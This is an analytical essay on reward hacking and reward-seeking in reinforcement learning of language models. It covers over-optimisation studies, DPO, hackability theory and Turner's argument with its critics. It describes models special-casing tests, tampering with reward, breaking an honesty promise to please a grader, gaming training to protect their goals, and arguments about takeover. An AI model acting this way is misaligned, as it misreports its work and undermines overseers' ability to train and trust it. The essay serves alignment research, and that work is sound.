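A much larger model judged the outputs after training on this reward. It classified 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking, and 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. Even at the largest size, the judge scored the reinforcement-trained model's answer below the supervised model's on 54.9% of questions. A second reward gave credit for words that also appeared in the reference answer. Under that reward, average quality rose above the supervised model's at all four sizes, although 11.9% to 25.5% of outputs still counted as hacks. The algorithm was the same, so changing the reward was enough to raise average quality from below the supervised model's to above it.

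The study is not a fair comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning, because the supervised stage never used the flawed reward and the reinforcement-trained models had extra training. The paper's text also gives no hacking rate for the supervised models.

Yao and colleagues nonetheless argue that reinforcement learning created new failures. In several settings, hacks were more common among outputs that earned more reward than the supervised model's output. This does not show that the failures were new. The reward deducts 0.01 per word, so if the supervised model needlessly refuses a question in 30 words and the reinforcement learning model refuses it in ten, the shorter refusal earns 0.2 more. It would be counted among the higher-reward hacks even though the supervised model had failed in the same way. The lower quality scores are better evidence that training on the crude reward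 did harm.

Their comparison of reinforcement learning algorithms is fairer because all the algorithms had the same supervised starting point and reward. An extreme reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and much less for anything else. Across three model sizes, 48% to 53% of outputs were hacks under GRPO, and 67% to 68% under RLOO. With DAPO, a relative of GRPO that clips updates differently, the rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. A study that uses one of these algorithms to represent reinforcement learning could therefore report a hacking rate about 20 points higher or lower than a study that uses another.

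### Learning from the same flawed preferences

Preference data allow closer comparisons because researchers can apply several methods to the same imperfect judgements. They can also measure over-optimisation, in which optimising a proxy further makes the true score worse.

In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels to supply the proxy reward. They then optimised the proxy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters.

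Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Setting the initial gold score to 0, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

R is the gold score. The constants a and b take different values for each method and depend on the reward model, with a describing the early benefit and b the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting level at e times that distance. In KL divergence, which is d², these factors are 4 and about 7.4. (The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

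Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it also predicted results well up to n = 60,000. For the same gain, reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-n does, and some of that movement may be unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare methods, so the formulas do not show that reinforcement learning exploits a flawed objective less.

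At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning and best-of-n had much more similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher. This comparison holds the initial policy, the tasks and the flawed signal fixed, and proxy score is a reasonable measure of the amount of optimisation, so the result is evidence against the idea that policy gradients are unusually prone to exploit a reward model. But best-of-n is not supervised training, and it can choose only from responses that the initial policy produces, whereas reinforcement learning can keep making responses that were once very rare more likely.

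DPO is closer to supervised learning. It needs no separate reward model and no new samples, only a fixed dataset in which people or a model preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻. Its loss on one pair is

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is the strength of the implied KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. All three over-optimised. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues described the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of responses did not relieve the problem.

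The form of the loss suggests how this can happen without any sampling. Suppose the reference model gives y⁺ and y⁻ a probability of 1% each, and training lowers them to 0.1% and 0.001%. The ratio between them has risen from 1 to 100, so the loss has fallen. But the preferred response is a tenth as likely as before, and about 1.9% of the probability has moved to responses that nobody compared. The loss's known floor of zero doesn't prevent this, because the loss approaches zero only as the gap between the two log-ratios grows without limit. On a pair that always has the same winner, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by pushing the two responses apart, whatever happens to the rest of the distribution.

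Rafailov and colleagues' results show that a fixed dataset does not prevent over-optimisation. Whether DPO over-optimises as much as reinforcement learning remains unclear from these results, because Rafailov and colleagues used different models, data and measures of quality from Gao and colleagues. Two curves of the same form can also have very different constants.

A newer study asks how much true reward any method can extract from imperfect preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation s. For a dataset of M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the average gain over the base policy is at most

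s √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The first limit, K, applies because a small change in the policy can raise its average reward only so much. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about the others, so the best a policy can do is pick the best suitable response from those 2M. The maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If we ignore p, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this second limit by only about 25%.

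In this model, the bound applies however the comparisons are used, whether through a reward model or directly, as in DPO. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of useful comparisons, the data can't support a larger gain in true performance, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The bound doesn't show which method loses more true performance when optimised too far.

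Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted square-root relationship by training proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The relationship fit the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. The tests used best-of-n selection and a direct reweighting of the base policy's responses, so they don't cover the dynamics of policy-gradient training.

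### Online and offline data

Some researchers expect fixed data to reduce reward hacking. *BiasGRPO* (2026), for example, states that a pre-collected dataset makes DPO less prone to it than reinforcement learning, citing earlier work and without testing the claim. On this view, what matters is whether the model learns from its own new outputs (online data) or from a fixed dataset (offline data), more than whether the signal is a reward or a label. The two distinctions cut across each other:

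| | Imitates approved outputs | Raises better outputs over worse ones |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
| Online data | Repeated filtered fine-tuning | PPO, GRPO, online DPO |

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) changed only the data source in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They started from the observation that a reward model trained on a set of preferences cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the set itself, and that sampling from the policy adds none. They proved that training a reward model and optimising it online has the same solutions as fitting the policy directly to the preferences, provided that policies and reward models can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is exact.

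In practice the online method did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text. Offline DPO used the original human preferences. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on those same preferences, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the new pair. The loss function, the settings and the number of gradient steps were the same. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one:

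| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Then offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Then online DPO instead | 56.1 | 60.8 |

This comparison comes closest to the standard set out above because it used the same base model, tasks, preferences and number of steps. Online training came out ahead, and it did so again when the researchers measured how well the policies fitted the preference data, with a KL penalty included. They added this second measure because online training might have won the first comparison by exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments.

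Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognising good summaries, and online training then searches only among policies that do well under simple rules. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A simple rule can also be a shortcut, such as preferring long responses, and online training would then search for policies that do well under it. Offline methods have the same weakness. Rafailov and colleagues found that less capable models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

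The experiment measured quality rather than exploitation. It was also a mild test, because the policy produced only one batch of 25 summaries per prompt, whereas in a long reinforcement learning run the policy can build on each exploit it finds. The experiment does show that online data does not necessarily make a model worse when the proxy is imperfect.

Online and offline training are vulnerable to different errors. An offline method gets no feedback on responses outside its dataset, so nothing corrects the policy if it drifts towards bad ones, as in the DPO example. An online method scores whatever the policy now produces, which corrects drift towards responses the grader rejects but reinforces drift towards responses it wrongly accepts. Online training should therefore do better when the grader remains accurate on the policy's new outputs, as the reward model seems to have done for summaries,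 and worse when the policy can reach a loophole, such as a vacuous definition that gets full marks from a coding grader.

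## Do arguments that reason from the highest-reward behaviour survive these limits?

The limits on policy gradients seriously weaken arguments that assume training will find the highest-scoring behaviour possible, but have much less effect on those that assume only that training strengthens behaviour that scores above the model's average.

### The argument in three steps

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a search for a policy that maximises expected reward. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) considers developers who use human feedback to train one powerful network on many difficult tasks, such as software development and novel-writing. She concludes that this path probably leads to AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures.

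An argument from this kind of training to a model that exploits or pursues its reward needs three steps:

1. Training favours policies that earn more reward.
2. Exploiting flaws in the reward, or pursuing reward itself, earns more than honest work.
3. Enough training therefore produces a model that exploits or pursues reward.

Each step of the argument has an optimum version, which holds only if training reaches the global optimum, and a step-by-step version, which requires only improvements within the model's reach.

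| Step | Optimum version | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours higher reward | The final policy earns as much reward as any policy could | Sampled behaviour that scores above the model's average becomes more common |
| Exploits earn more | The best policy of all exploits the reward | Some exploit that the model already samples beats its average attempt |
| Result | The model exploits every flaw that adds reward | The model exploits the flaws it comes across, for as long as they pay |

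The optimum version is attractive because it lets us predict what a trained model will do without knowing anything about the starting model. The step-by-step version requires facts such as how often the starting model samples an exploit and how often the grader accepts it.

Grokking is weak evidence that reinforcement learning would reach an exploit the policy almost never tries. A defender of the optimum version could cite it, since it is the usual evidence that gradient descent reaches distant optima whatever path it takes. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Researchers who examined such networks found that the general solution had been growing gradually while memorised answers still dominated the output. But those networks learned from labels, so every example contributed to the gradient whether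 or not the network already answered it correctly. In reinforcement learning, an exploit that the policy almost never samples contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that value reward above everything else. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

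One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish, bins and arm movements. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. More generally, if an agent never tries tampering with its reward, it never gets rewarded for tampering, so training does not push it to tamper.

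He thinks convergence theorems do not settle the matter because their conditions fail in the real world. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually produce a policy of travelling there to take it. But a real agent does not explore every state, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

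Another common argument is that training selects for high reward, so it must select for agents that want reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

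The policy-gradient formula supports the core of this objection, since the less probable a behaviour is, the less training pushes towards it. Turner acknowledged two limits to the objection. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradients, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn from rollouts without building an explicit model of the environment. He had also written that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This second gap matters a great deal today because a language model, unlike the robot, has read about rewards, graders and reward hacking before its first rollout, so it can already produce reasoning about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

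### Does tracking reward need special exploration?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the essay's comments. He argued that limited exploration could plausibly make an agent learn task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Real graders make mistakes on ordinary tasks, so ordinary rollouts already include failures that earn reward and successes that don't, even if the agent never tries anything as unusual as seizing a button.

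In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden found it plausible that an AI would never learn to pursue reward if reward and task completion differ only when it takes control of the reward. He found this less plausible if small differences between the two are always present. For instance, a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will score highest.

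Under the two-answer formula, a behaviour the policy already tries can spread much faster than one it almost never tries, even if it gains far less reward. Suppose honest work passes the grader on 98% of tasks, and working out what the grader rewards passes on all of them. If the policy reasons about the grader in 5% of its rollouts, that share reaches one half in about 620 units of time. Now suppose that tampering with the reward gains a full point, but the policy attempts it only once in a billion rollouts. Tampering then takes about 500 million units to reach one half.

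So Christiano's reply is strong for a model that learns to predict its grader, but much weaker for tampering that requires an unusual action. It also doesn't show that the model will necessarily come to want reward. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, pointed out in the comments that reward and task completion may coincide in an agent's early experience, so the agent could come to want either or both. An agent that wanted task completion and understood its own training might avoid experiences that would change that goal. Byrnes also noted that regularisation, which favours some networks over others for reasons unrelated to reward, could favour a policy that earned slightly less reward.

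These replies depend on when the grader's mistakes show up. If they show up early and often, training separates the two goals while the agent is still easy to change. By the time late mistakes appear, the agent may already have settled on one goal.

### Agents that plan or adapt

An agent that plans can choose an action it has never taken if its model of the environment predicts that the action will earn a high reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, searches through possible moves before each turn and favours those with a high estimated value. A planner with an accurate enough model could find a way to tamper with its reward without first discovering it by chance during training.

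Turner and a commenter, Jacob Cannell, disagreed about whether such an agent would do so. In Turner's example, training has rewarded an agent for collecting raspberries, and a maze now contains a blueberry that gives 100 times as much reward. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, so it stays out of the maze. Cannell objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the larger reward, and would go and get it. The answer depends on how the agent compares plans. Cannell is right if it adds up predicted reward, but an agent that judges plans by what it has already learned to value could avoid the blueberry, much as some people avoid an addictive drug because they know what it would do to them.

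Planning also creates a source of error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model of the environment as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. A planner may therefore pursue an exploit that works only in its model. That would limit the damage from some exploits, but not from those the model predicts correctly.

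Even a model-free method can train a policy that adapts to reward, though not every trained policy does. If one lever gives a reward 80% of the time and another 20%, a simple network with no memory learns to pull the better lever. If the reward rates are swapped after training ends, the network keeps pulling the same lever.

A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to respond to a swap. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the levers have just been swapped. Each failure in a row multiplies the odds of a swap by four, so the probability is about 39% after three failures and about 72% after four. The best policy changes levers after the fourth failure, and the network can do this without further changes to its parameters. REINFORCE could train both networks, but only the second learns a policy whose choices depend on recent rewards. So we can't conclude that a policy does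 no planning just because its training algorithm does none.

### Exploiting a reward and valuing it

A coding model can hard-code test answers without having any concept of reward, since training may simply have made hard-coding more common. By contrast, *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term training-gamer for a model that understands the process that produces its reward and explicitly tries to do well by it. A terminal training-gamer values doing well by that process for its own sake, while an instrumental one seeks reward as a means to something else it values. For example, it might expect a low score to lead developers to change its goals.

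Frequent reward hacking is therefore not enough to refute Turner's argument. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, because "To get a higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well or an imitation of texts about AI. It could also describe reward as a means to some other goal, or as what the model ultimately values.

In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", the model tampered with its reward 0.14% of the time. This fits Turner's view better than the opposing one, because a model that cared mainly about reward would probably have tampered more often. But the researchers tested for tampering without training on it, so the rate does not show what the model would do after being rewarded for tampering.

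Instrumental reward-seeking makes the question even harder. Suppose several capable models have different goals, and each tries to score as highly as possible in training so that developers leave its goals alone. If they all succeed, they behave identically, and the covariance between reward and any particular goal is zero. Training then favours no model over the others, whether it values reward, shares its designers' goals, or values something else.

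### Hacking needs only one bad step

The definition of hackability given by Skalse and colleagues does not require an optimum. Let J₁(π) be the expected proxy reward of policy π and J₂(π) its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, with

J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π)

In other words, changing from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Consider three policies for the coding model:

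| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: weak honest attempts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: better honest attempts | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: special-casing the tests | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Moving from A to B raises both rewards. Moving from B to C raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. C is not optimal, since some other policy might score 1. The change can also be small. A policy that uses B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time earns a proxy reward of 0.604 and a true reward of 0.595.

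Skalse and colleagues also use the example of a robot that can clean three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, these rewards are unhackable. They become hackable once it can choose at random. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom half the time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

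Their main theorem generalises this example. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that one's. On such a set, two rewards are hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically.

The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state:

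J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The two rewards therefore define two directions of steepest increase in the space of possible visit counts. Unless these directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. This is still true among policies whose proxy score is close to the best, because that set also contains an open set.

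Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues originally stated that for any reward, and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is another reward that is not constant, ranks the policies differently and is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this also requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, they always do. If the original reward ranks the first policy higher, any other reward that isn't constant must either give the same ranking or reverse it, which makes the two rewards a hackable pair. The paper describes the omission as a minor oversight that doesn't affect the broader conclusions.

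A proxy can be hackable under this definition even if training never takes the bad step. A small gradient step on the proxy lowers the true reward only when the gradients of the two rewards with respect to the model's parameters are more than 90 degrees apart. Suppose the coding model starts with 90% A, 9.9% B and 0.1% C. At first, training mostly replaces A with B, so the true reward rises. Once A is rare, most of the remaining gain in proxy reward comes from replacing B with C, and the true reward falls. The hackable proxy therefore does harm only if training continues to that point.

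Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimisation led to hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also suggest that future definitions should account for how likely training is to encounter each policy. Propensity and exposure supply this kind of information.

### Can training make a model pursue reward?

To find out whether a model pursues reward, researchers need a case in which the grader rewards something other than what everyone else wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader. Most of the researchers were from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and they worked with colleagues at OpenAI.

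The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured whose preference each copy followed. They did not put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They always included another authority whose preference conflicted with the grader's, because in early trials with only one authority, models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing.

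To check the method, they applied it to versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had learned to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right one each time.

Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, although the trend varied in strength between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at using what they had learned from the documents.

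In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards task completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards task completion did not make it less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. This suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward, at least in this environment.

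Training a model to exploit rewards may also make it more inclined to pursue them. Højmark and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version that others had trained to reward hack. This suggests that exploiting a reward and valuing it may be related, even though they are different things.

The study also bears on Turner's point about exploration. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward.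 So some current models already think about graders often enough for training to reinforce the habit, and in at least one of them, thinking about the grader helps to earn reward.

The measurements cannot show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In one transcript, which they say they selected as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number and the late checkpoint gave an even one because a note in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser requires an agent to make this kind of choice reliably, but the two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only 39% to 42% of transcripts, even in evaluations designed to elicit them.

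### Which versions hold up?

These limits most weaken the claim that a model will seize control of its reward because no other policy could score higher. That claim needs an explanation of how the model would first sample the relevant actions, or how it could plan them without having tried them. If Cotra's conclusion about takeover relies on a model taking control of its reward, it needs the same explanation and reasons to expect the attempt to succeed.

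These limits hardly affect the claim that training will amplify exploits the model already samples. That claim requires only that the exploits earn more reward than the model's average attempt and that training lasts long enough. Turner's objection does not apply here, because he was arguing about what models value, not about whether they find unintended solutions.

The claim that training produces models that pursue reward has become more plausible since 2022, because language models now begin reinforcement learning with a concept of reward. The o3 results are good evidence that sensitivity to the grader can grow during training, but they come from a single run without safety training. It is hard to test whether the usual safety training would remove that sensitivity, because a model that seeks the grader's approval would also try to do well on the safety training.

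Some of the weakened arguments could also hold again for more capable models. Such a model may be able to work out a tampering strategy from its environment's code in a single rollout, even if a less capable model would sample that strategy only once in a billion rollouts. The step-by-step version of the argument would then apply.
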